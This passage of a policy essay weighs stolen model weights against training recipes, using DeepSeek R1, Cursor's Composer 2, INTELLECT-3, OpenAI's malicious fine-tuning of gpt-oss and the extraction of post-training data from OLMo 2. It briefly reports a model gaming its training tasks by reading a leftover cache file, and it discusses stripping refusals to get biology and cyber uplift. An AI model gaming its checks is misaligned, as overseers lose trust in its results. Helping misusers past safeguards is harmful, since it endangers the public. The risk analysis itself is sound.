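| **Smaller public base** | x | 47.0 |
| **V3-Base** | 15.6 | 77.9 |

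Value here means points gained over someone who has only the smaller public base, which scores x. Having both the weights and the recipe is then worth 77.9 − 15.6 − 47.0 + x, or 15.3 + x, points more than the sum of their separate values. A score can't be negative, so the difference is at least 15.3 points, and the weights and the recipe were complements on this test. The recipe with a mediocre public base scored 47.0, much higher than the 15.6 for V3-Base with no recipe.

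That last comparison understates the value of the weights, because it assumes that whoever holds V3-Base does nothing with it. Percentage points on a maths test also don't measure months of lead. Still, the table supports one part of the argument for guarding recipes, which is that a new training method can be worth more than a better base model for a while. But the right-hand column shows that once everyone has the recipe, the better base is worth 31 extra points. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern. Given the same number of examples, a 104-billion-parameter model learned less than their trillion-parameter model and levelled off at a lower score.

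### Did the base already know how to reason?

One objection to this measurement is that the recipe may have added little, because V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of reasoning written by other models. DeepSeek says it pretrained only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text on purpose, but concedes that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think this exposure helped the base model produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

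DeepSeek gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1 came out, so the base at least cannot have learned from o1. DeepSeek also applied about 10,000 steps of the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Reinforcement learning therefore works on a base that was not trained on a reasoning model's output, although this test can't rule out help from older models' answers. The gain was also much smaller than for V3-Base, so the test is weak evidence of how much V3-Base benefited from such text.

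For the question of theft, it doesn't matter much who is right. If V3-Base could already partly reason, some of the credit for R1 belongs to the weights, which the thief has, rather than to the recipe. The web now contains far more text written by reasoning models than it did in 2024, so a base model from 2026 was probably trained on more of it, and a thief may need less of a recipe to get it to reason.

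### Post-training takes a larger share

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to compare improvements of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more computing power the developer would have needed in the original training to reach the same score without the improvement. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

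Davidson and colleagues reviewed published work on tool use, prompting, software that organises a model's work, choosing the best of several answers, and better training data, but ran no experiments of their own. Most of the improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase, though the benefit varied a lot by task. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

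The V3 assistant fits the picture from 2023, since its post-training took about 0.2% of the total. R1 does not, because its share was 5%, perhaps 25 times as much, though still small for what it achieved. The gain is hard to express in Davidson's terms, because we would need to know how much pretraining would take a model to 78% on AIME without this kind of reinforcement learning. Of the other models DeepSeek tested, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16.0%. More pretraining might never have reached that 78% at a price anyone would pay.

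*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger hardware budgets and better pretraining methods together increase effective training compute more than tenfold each year, and that post-training improvements raise this to more than thirtyfold. That would make post-training worth about a factor of 3 a year, or roughly a third of total progress on a logarithmic scale. The figure rests on rough estimates of the individual trends, and no one has measured it directly.

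The share of computing power that developers spend on post-training is harder to establish, because the leading companies say little about it. As late as January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described improvements after pretraining as significant and low in cost. DeepSeek's figures are from the same month and are probably too low for frontier models in 2026. Developers have a clear reason to spend more, since R1-Zero was still improving late in its run, Hu and colleagues saw no sign that more questions would stop helping, and Tang and colleagues needed three rounds of reinforcement learning for their largest model.

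If a developer spent as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, a thief with the base weights would have half of the total computation instead of 95%. Even if the method were public, the thief would need a large cluster to supply the rest.

### What a thief with V3-Base would have lacked

If someone had stolen V3-Base in late 2024 and DeepSeek had never published anything, the thief would have lacked about $300,000 of computation, 80,000 questions with checkable answers, software for reinforcement learning on a very large model, and the knowledge that rewarding correct answers was enough. That knowledge was probably the most valuable of these. It takes only a few sentences to explain, but without it the thief might have pursued the same dead ends as DeepSeek.

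DeepSeek's own progress suggests roughly how long that would have taken. OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret, but DeepSeek released a model about as good four months after o1 appeared. By December it was already using an early reasoning model to help train V3. Four months may be too short an estimate, because DeepSeek had already invented GRPO and may have begun before o1 appeared. A thief would also have needed researchers of similar quality. By contrast, once DeepSeek published its method, Hu and colleagues took about two months to repeat the central step on a smaller model.

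I roughly estimate that, for mathematics and competition programming, a well-equipped thief without the recipe would have been two to six months behind one who had it. This puts T at six months or less in the first section's bound, V(W) ≥ V(W and R) − T. V3-Base alone would therefore have been worth nearly as much as the pair to anyone whose lead over rivals was counted in years, but much less than the pair to someone with a six-month lead. A group without a few hundred processors and people who can run them would have got little from V3-Base, however long it had, before DeepSeek released R1 for free.

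The estimate would be longer for agents. Training a model on a maths question requires only a reference answer, but training it on software engineering requires a working copy of each program, tests that catch bad fixes, and enough machines to run everything many thousands of times. Developers now build or buy these environments in bulk. DeepSeek's paper couldn't supply them because DeepSeek had barely started on them.

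## Cursor's Composer 2: post-training another company's weights

DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model, but a thief would have to work on someone else's, without the maker's recipe or advice. The closest lawful equivalent is a company that takes another developer's published weights and trains them further with its own data and engineers. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, did this in March 2026 with Composer 2, a model for software engineering. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in January.

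Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, credited the improvement over earlier Composer models to its "first continued pretraining run" but did not mention that the run started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer called Fynn found the internal name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the service's responses, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger then admitted that leaving out the Kimi base had been "a miss". Moonshot's reply, which Willison (2026) reproduces, confirmed that K2.5 was the foundation and said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names K2.5 as the base model.

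Cursor calls K2.5 its base model, but K2.5 could already work as a coding agent, which means Moonshot had post-trained it. Cursor therefore appears to have started from a finished checkpoint whose weights already contained the results of Moonshot's recipe.

### How Cursor retrained K2.5

Cursor considered the open models K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, which comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. It tested their knowledge of programming, their ability to keep track of many edits to a file, and how well they predicted Cursor's private code. K2.5 scored 83.2% on the knowledge test, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek did best on the other two tests. Cursor chose K2.5 because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

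Cursor deliberately ignored how well the three models worked as agents, because reinforcement learning can change those abilities so much that early scores predict the final result poorly. If that is right, a well-equipped thief would care mostly about the pretraining in a stolen checkpoint, and a stolen base model would be worth almost as much to them as the finished model.

The first phase was continued pretraining, the same next-token training as before but mostly on code. Cursor followed it with a short round of supervised training on coding tasks. To check that continued pretraining was worthwhile, Cursor gave a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of it and then the same reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting Cursor's code also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. Three versions of one model are weak evidence,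 but the result fits the pattern in DeepSeek's scores, where the same recipe achieved more on a better base.

The second phase was reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The model received a codebase and a request, and could read and edit files, run commands and search the web. It made several attempts at each task and was rewarded for correct, concise and well-engineered code. Cursor added smaller rewards for things its customers would notice, such as coding style, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

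Because of these extra rewards, Cursor dropped GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts are correct, but eight earn 1.00 and eight earn 0.99 for slightly worse style, the standard deviation is 0.005. The advantages under GRPO are then +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had failed completely. Without the division, they are only +0.005 and −0.005.

Cursor also wanted quick answers to easy requests. It subtracted a penalty for effort,

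C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. An extra unit of effort costs (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as x grows. A wasted step therefore costs the model more on a short task than on one that takes hundreds of steps.

For tasks too long to fit in the model's working memory, Cursor trained the model to summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so the model learns what to write down.

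Some of the difficulties were numerical. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, and the software that generated answers sometimes chose different ones from the software that updated the weights. Cursor recorded which parameters were used to generate each answer and made the training software use the same ones. It also found that a fast approximation for division ruined training after about a hundred steps, though the same approximation did no harm elsewhere. A thief would not find this know-how in a weight file, but Cursor worked it out itself and then published it.

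### What Cursor already had

Composer 2 came out less than three months after K2.5, but Cursor had started developing its training recipe earlier. It released Composer 1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning, in October 2025 (Willison, 2025). The next version, Composer 1.5, already used the summarising technique.

Cursor also reused Anyrun for training, a system it had built for its product that runs untrusted code on hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines per cluster. The model practised with the same tools that customers use, connected to a copy of Cursor's own servers. Cursor could turn real requests from its engineers into tests, and the technical report credits just over 50 people. The company was also rich for a start-up, with annual revenue of more than $2 billion according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*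 (2026).

Cursor's recipe built on GRPO, which DeepSeek had published, and on a method of limiting drift that Moonshot, the maker of the weights, had used for an earlier Kimi model. Some of Moonshot's know-how was therefore already public.

### The scores before and after

Cursor reported scores on three tests. It wrote CursorBench itself, from its engineers' real coding sessions. Outside groups wrote the other two, SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests repairs to real software, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line, but Cursor ran those too. A coding agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, so the table gives K2.5's scores both in Cursor's harness and as Moonshot reported them.

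| Test | K2.5, as Moonshot reported | K2.5, in Cursor's harness | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | – | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than K2.5 in the same harness, but only 0.7 points higher than the score Moonshot had reported for K2.5. Much of Cursor's training may therefore have gone into recovering performance that K2.5 lost in an unfamiliar harness. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is at least 10.9 points on either comparison, which is much stronger evidence that Cursor's recipe made the model more capable.

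The gain on CursorBench is the largest and the hardest to check, because no outsider can run the test. Cursor argues that public tests are too tidy and often leak into training data. The typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the two versions of SWE-bench, and its description is much shorter and vaguer. These are sensible reasons to write a new test, but Composer 2 had practised in simulated Cursor sessions. K2.5 beat Composer 1 on both public tests but lost to it on CursorBench, 36.0 to 38.0, which suggests that the test measures familiarity with Cursor's product as well as skill.

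Cursor's results bear on, but do not settle, whether post-training adds new abilities or only draws out what the weights already contain. If reinforcement learning only made the model choose familiar solutions more reliably, its average score should rise, but the share of tasks it solves at least once in several attempts should hardly change. Both rose during Composer 2's training, which Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, took as a sign that the model was learning new solution paths. However, the second measure can also rise without new solutions. A model that solves a task 1% of the time has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If training raises the rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%, even though the model could already find the solution before training.

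### A quarter of the computing power

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model went into the base, which would mean that Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. DeepSeek's post-training was about 5% of the total for R1. Robinson had a reason to stress Cursor's share, because he was answering people who said that Composer 2 was just K2.5 with extra reinforcement learning. He gave no processor-hours.

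Cursor hasn't said what its share cost. If the base had cost the same as DeepSeek's pretraining of V3-Base, about $5.3 million, Cursor's training would have cost about $16 million at the same prices. This estimate is rough because K2.5 is a larger model, and the figure leaves out wages and failed experiments.

On this account, K2.5 saved Cursor only a quarter of the computation, and Cursor used enough to have pretrained a similar model itself. Cursor may still have been right to start from K2.5, because pretraining usually needs thousands of closely connected processors in one place. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which can be split among separate clusters, and Cursor's run used processors in three regions. The weights also spared Cursor the risk of a failed pretraining run and gave it the results of Moonshot's data and pretraining know-how. A base model's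 share of the total computation is therefore a poor measure of its value to a company that has never made one.

Cursor trained the same K2.5 checkpoint further for Composer 2.5, which it released in May. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor said its own training used 85% of the total computing power, nearly six times what the base model had taken. Composer's score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7 to 79.8. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that this time an independent testing company, Artificial Analysis, also evaluated the model, ranking it third on its index of coding agents.

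Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model sometimes cheated. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one case in which it found a leftover cache file and worked out the deleted code's signature from it. A thief could learn about the feature-deletion method from a blog post, but would still have to find and close these loopholes.

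### The same base with an outsider's recipe

Cursor added its own training to Moonshot's, so Composer 2 does not allow a clean comparison of two recipes. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison. Prime Intellect, a company that publishes tools for training models, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a true base model with 106 billion parameters. Z.ai, which made the base model, had post-trained it into a finished model, GLM-4.5-Air.

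Prime Intellect first fine-tuned the base on about six million examples from public datasets, many of them solutions written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. A smaller round of fine-tuning taught the model to use tools. The company then ran reinforcement learning on about 70,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, together with tasks in web research and software repair. It built the problem sets from published collections and released every environment.

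Both models went through the same tests, which Prime Intellect ran:

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai's recipe) | INTELLECT-3 (Prime Intellect's recipe) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition maths | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| GPQA, science questions | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 73.9 | 81.9 |

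INTELLECT-3 scored higher on all six tests, though the margins on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are small. So an outsider with public data got at least as much reasoning ability from these weights as their maker had. None of these tests measures long tasks with tools, and Z.ai may have cared more about other abilities. Prime Intellect also worked later, when Z.ai had moved on to GLM-4.6. That model is more than three times as large and beat INTELLECT-3 on both maths tests and on programming.

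The whole project, including comparison runs, took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 processors. Senghaas and colleagues don't report its cost. If the cluster had run continuously, it would have used about 740,000 processor-hours, or $1.5 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its weaker H800s. This estimate is five times what DeepSeek reported for R1, but it includes experiments that DeepSeek left out. It excludes wages and the cost of writing the six million examples, which other people had paid for.

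Anyone can now download Prime Intellect's training software and environments, which its *INTELLECT-3* page lists under permissive licences, so a thief with a stolen base model could use them too. The thief would still need machines and a service for running untrusted code, since Prime Intellect's programming tasks alone used more than 4,000 isolated environments at once.

### From published weights to stolen ones

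Both companies had help that a thief would lack, because Moonshot and Z.ai publish papers about their models. Even small details in these papers can matter. Prime Intellect trained with an optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights) called Muon, because earlier research had found that models pretrained with Muon respond best to further training with it. Someone who stole a closed model would have to guess which optimiser its maker had used. A wrong guess would probably not make the training fail, since Cursor used AdamW for Composer 2 and Muon for Composer 2.5.

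The software for running the model is a bigger difference. Public programs can run K2.5, and Fireworks used its own machines to generate the attempts for Cursor's reinforcement learning. A closed model may have an unpublished design and run only on its developer's code. A thief could probably write replacement code good enough for plain use, but further training is more sensitive to flaws in that code, as Cursor found with its division shortcut. Prime Intellect had the same software mismatch as Ring-Zero's developers, and reports that the mismatch could crash a run days after it began.

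A thief would also have trouble keeping the model current. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a new architecture, in July 2026, according to Kimi's announcement. A company that builds on open models can move to the next one, but a thief has to break in again. Even a lawful user can lose its supply of models, though. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told two US House committees in November that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX had bought Cursor in August, and the two companies had already begun training a much larger model from scratch.

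Cursor left a name in its responses, and the developer Fynn found it within hours. Thieves who sell a model built on stolen weights risk being exposed by a similarly small slip. Secret use inside a laboratory or a government carries much less of this risk.

In other ways a state would be better placed than Cursor. It could give stolen weights to a domestic AI company that already trains large models and has a post-training recipe, environments and a cluster. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have all of these, so they would start roughly where Cursor was in January 2026, or further ahead. Unless its partner had a coding product, the state would probably lack the stream of real customer work that Cursor has.

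### How much of the maker's recipe a rival one replaces

Here R′ is a recipe that the holder of the weights already has or can get. Prime Intellect's results suggest that V(W and R′) can equal or exceed V(W and R) when R is the recipe of a company like Z.ai and the skill is reasoning. Cursor's results suggest the same for coding agents, although the checkpoint already included Moonshot's post-training. A thief with a good recipe of its own would gain little from the maker's recipe for that model.

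This may not hold for the leading closed laboratories, whose recipes could be considerably better than Moonshot's or Z.ai's. In Cursor's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat Composer 2 on all three benchmarks, by 2.6 to 4.8 points. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that lead came from better pretraining or a better recipe. If it came from pretraining, a thief who took the weights would get that advantage too.

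The time needed depends on whether the thief already has a recipe. For reasoning, a skilled team at Prime Intellect took two months with good tools. For agents, Cursor took five months to get from Composer 1 to Composer 2, and it had built much of its infrastructure before that. As a rough guess, a capable team starting with stolen base weights and published tools would need six months to a year to build a competitive coding agent.

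AI agents may shorten this work. *RSI-Prime* (2026) gave an agent running on GLM-5.3 ten hours to post-train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open base model, for each of six tests. Over three attempts, the trained models averaged 84% on school mathematics and 79% on short programming problems, but only 14% on AIME 2025. Results varied widely between runs, with scores on a writing test ranging from 26 to 53. Agents like this can already do routine post-training on small models, but these results don't show that they can replace a team like Cursor's on a model with a trillion parameters.

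## OpenAI's gpt-oss test: what the developer's own methods add for a misuser

Cursor and Prime Intellect trained other companies' models to be better at programming and reasoning. Someone who wants to misuse a stolen model has a narrower aim, such as getting help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Outsiders can't easily measure how much the developer's recipe would help with that, because they don't have the recipe. OpenAI tried to measure it on its own model. Before publishing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this "malicious fine-tuning".

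### An attacker with OpenAI's methods

The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled engineers, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of extra training on a finished one. That budget is at least three times the $294,000 DeepSeek reported for turning V3-Base into R1.

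OpenAI played the attacker using what Wallace and colleagues describe as its most effective internal techniques, along with the same training software it uses for its own reasoning models. An ordinary misuser would have neither. The test therefore comes close to measuring V(W and R) for a misuser who has a finished checkpoint and much of the developer's recipe.

OpenAI made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused harmful requests, and further versions that also had specialist training, one for each field. Outsiders have already published non-refusing versions of many open models, so a misuser doesn't need the developer's recipe for that step. The recipe's value to a misuser therefore depends on how much the specialist training adds.

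Wallace and colleagues compared the results with o3, a stronger reasoning model whose weights OpenAI keeps private, and with three open models that they did not train further: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also asked whether gpt-oss could reach "High", a danger level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on hazardous capabilities. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

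The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left this out of their tests because gpt-oss was not close to the High level in this category and had already been trained on many such tasks, so they expected more training to add little. They did not test that expectation, although Banerjee thought help with AI research was the most valuable thing a stolen model could offer.

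### Biology: a gain that came mostly from fewer refusals and web access

OpenAI used four main tests. The table shows the results that Wallace and colleagues report for the specially trained gpt-oss. Some of the expert scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release.

| Biology test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
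|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions about biological threats | about 20% | above | below | level with all three |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | below | below | above |
| Little-known specialist knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | below | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |

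The biggest improvement was on the long answers. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused the questions, while the trained version beat the experts. Most of this improvement doesn't measure new knowledge, because a model that refuses may still know the answers. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to web browsing, and some to greater skill in the subject.

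The released gpt-oss already beat the open models on the unpublished lab procedures, so that advantage came with the weights. On the published procedures, gpt-oss stayed below the experts even after OpenAI added training data aimed at this weakness. The one-point lead over o3 on specialist knowledge means very little, since o3 came first on that test too in the model card, which reports tests on the final release version.

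SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Wallace and colleagues also spent more computing power on each question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer, but this did not help.

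OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained on the full datasets. The two models did about equally well in biology, so a misuser would probably gain little by quickly restoring the missing half.

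More thorough filtering may work better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a model whose pretraining data had been cleared of text on biological hazards was over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities through fine-tuning than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. If a checkpoint lacks the knowledge, a misuser who has the training method must still find the data.

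### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

OpenAI tested hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles that players solve by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. It trained gpt-oss on 264 of these, mostly at high-school and college level, and held back the professional ones for the final test. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The trained model scored slightly higher than the released one, but within the margin of error. According to the model card, it scored 3 points below o3.

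The second test used five simulated computer networks, in which the model had to carry out an operation from start to finish. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints.

Removing refusals and adding web access had helped most in biology, but they did little or nothing in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

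In most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw, the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking. The model had already been trained extensively to work as an agent before release, so the researchers were not surprised that a few hundred more puzzles made little difference. They also tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points.

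A misuser can also make up for a weaker model by trying more often. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go by fitting the curve

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, every attempt is a fresh chance. If it is lower, the model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason, and further attempts add less. On this curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching for weaknesses on their own machines could afford that, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's live system would be hard to hide.

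### How much of the recipe a misuser needs

The gpt-oss results suggest that, for a finished checkpoint, having the training know-how as well as the weights is only slightly more useful for misuse than having the weights alone. In cybersecurity, the specialist training added nothing that the tests could reliably detect. In biology it helped, but a misuser could get most of the improvement from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and a web browser.

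OpenAI applied its own training methods to gpt-oss with a generous budget, and the resulting model was usually no better than o3. Someone who stole o3's weights and removed its refusals would therefore have had a model that was usually at least as capable, without any of OpenAI's specialist training. For this kind of misuse, a better checkpoint was worth more than the training methods.

However, the test used much less extra training than Cursor gave K2.5. An attacker who trained gpt-oss on Cursor's scale would probably get more out of it than the attacker OpenAI imagined, especially in cybersecurity, where the model's main weakness was general skill as an agent. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why their training may have fallen short, including very basic tools and small datasets that covered only some of the relevant skills.

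OpenAI did not apply its methods to Kimi K2 or the other open models. This strengthens its case for releasing gpt-oss, because a specially trained gpt-oss with web access barely beat rivals that had neither advantage. But a thief with a frontier checkpoint would want to know how much the same methods would add to better weights, and the test does not show this. DeepSeek's method added more to V3-Base than to a weaker base model, so the gain on gpt-oss may be a poor guide to the gain on a frontier model.

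Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. A novice, the kind of misuser the High threshold is meant to cover, could not have done this training but could still benefit if someone more skilled did it and passed on the weights. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model and releases the weights. OpenAI put that case outside the scope of its study, along with attackers with more resources than the one it imagined. A state that stole a model would be such an attacker.

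### Checks on a developer's own test

OpenAI ran this test while deciding whether to release the models, and it had an interest in the outcome. Wallace and colleagues wrote in the original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the results had contributed to the decision to release. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, they wrote instead that the results had led them to believe "the net new harm" was limited.

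METR reviewed the method before release, under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve what METR published. It made 17 recommendations and considered six urgent. OpenAI fully carried out five of the six, for example by fixing a test that had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights, and METR could only propose changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI also had METR delete a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

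OpenAI only partly met the sixth urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had fixed thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them, which weakens the claim that gpt-oss was safely below High. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests, all except the one on published lab procedures. So the judgement that o3 was below High, and that a slightly weaker model must be too, seems to have depended heavily on one kind of question.

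All of these tests also measure the real danger only indirectly. Most of the biology questions are harmless and check single steps that experts consider difficult, so a good score doesn't show that a novice could complete the work in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, a low score is more informative, because Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all the simulated networks.

OpenAI's researchers also raised a problem with their main argument for release, which was that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do. If every developer makes that argument in turn, small increases in capability can still add up to a dangerous level.

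### The models of 2026

OpenAI's stronger models soon far outperformed gpt-oss. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later reached 76%, according to GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance*. OpenAI's specialist training of gpt-oss had changed its score by less than the margin of error. The jump from 27% to 76% fits the view that hacking ability depends mostly on general skill as an agent, although the scores alone don't show whether the gain came from better pretraining, better post-training or better tools.

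In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on updated versions of the four biology tests it had used for gpt-oss. The model scored 52% on practical virology, and on all four tests it outscored essentially every expert who had taken them. The next model later scored 68% on a test of very rare expert knowledge, about nine points above GPT-5.5, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Some of the question sets have changed since 2025, so these scores can't be compared directly with those of gpt-oss.

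These tests measured a new model as its developer built it, so they don't show whether specialist training would still add as little as it did in 2025. GPT-5.5 refused most of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, which left too few answers to judge. A thief with the weights could remove the refusals, so scores on such tasks understate what a stolen model could do.

In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cybersecurity abilities of open and closed models. Open models were closer to the frontier than in 2025, when they had lagged by 6 to 10 months. AISI cautioned that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If they do, a misuser could wait for an equally good open model instead of stealing a closed one.

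It is still hard to say how much further such a misuser could push an open model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* holds that any worst-case assessment of an open model must consider malicious fine-tuning, but that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate its effects. A misuser with a 2026 training recipe would have stronger methods, but a finished 2026 checkpoint would already contain more of the gains from those methods.

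## OLMo 2: recovering post-training data from the weights

Post-training changes the weights, so a thief who takes a finished checkpoint may get part of the recipe with it, whereas the cases so far treat the recipe as something the holder of the weights either has or lacks. Banerjee thinks weights reveal little beyond the architecture, and Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, similarly calls published weights "only a shallow snapshot" of the training process. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less sure. They argue that a developer must adequately protect its weights before it can protect its insights, partly because of what the weights can reveal.

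In a reply to Banerjee's post, one reader doubted that current models contain knowledge of their developers' methods, but thought some of the training data might be recoverable from the weights. Researchers have tested the second idea.

### Getting a model to write its own training examples

In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues, most of them then at Google DeepMind, tried to recover the supervised examples used to fine-tune OLMo 2. They studied this model because its maker, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data, so they could compare what they recovered with the originals. After pretraining, the institute fine-tuned the model on 939,000 supervised examples, then on 378,000 preference comparisons, and finally used reinforcement learning on 30,000 problems.

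Developers put a fixed format around the questions and answers they use in post-training, but usually not around earlier training data. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 the start of this format with no question in it, so the model wrote both a question and an answer. Because it had learned to associate the format with its post-training examples, its text tended to resemble them. The researchers collected a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about five times as many answers during its training, so a thief could easily generate a million. Customers of a closed model generally can't use this method because the company controls the format, but a thief with the weights can.

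How much training data the researchers recovered depends on how similarity is measured. A common method counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and accepts a match if the two are at least 90% alike. By that standard, almost none of the first 100,000 samples matched a training example. But one sample that scored only 70% reproduced an arithmetic question exactly, with the correct answer and nearly the same working, and changed only the wrong options in the multiple-choice list.

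Barbero and colleagues therefore used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The same pair scored 0.99 on this measure, where identical texts score 1. After reading samples at various scores, they counted anything above 0.95 as recovered. They estimate that character matching undercounts the recoverable data by a factor of at least ten.

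The tenfold figure depends on the threshold, as the researchers acknowledge, and unrelated-looking texts also score fairly high. Text that OLMo 2 wrote without the post-training format scored 0.857 on average against its closest training example, compared with 0.892 for text with the format. So an average of 0.892 doesn't mean the model reproduced 89% of its data. Similarity of meaning is still the better measure for questions about theft. Exact wording matters for a credit card number or a copyrighted page, but a thief who wants to train another model only needs examples that teach the same thing.

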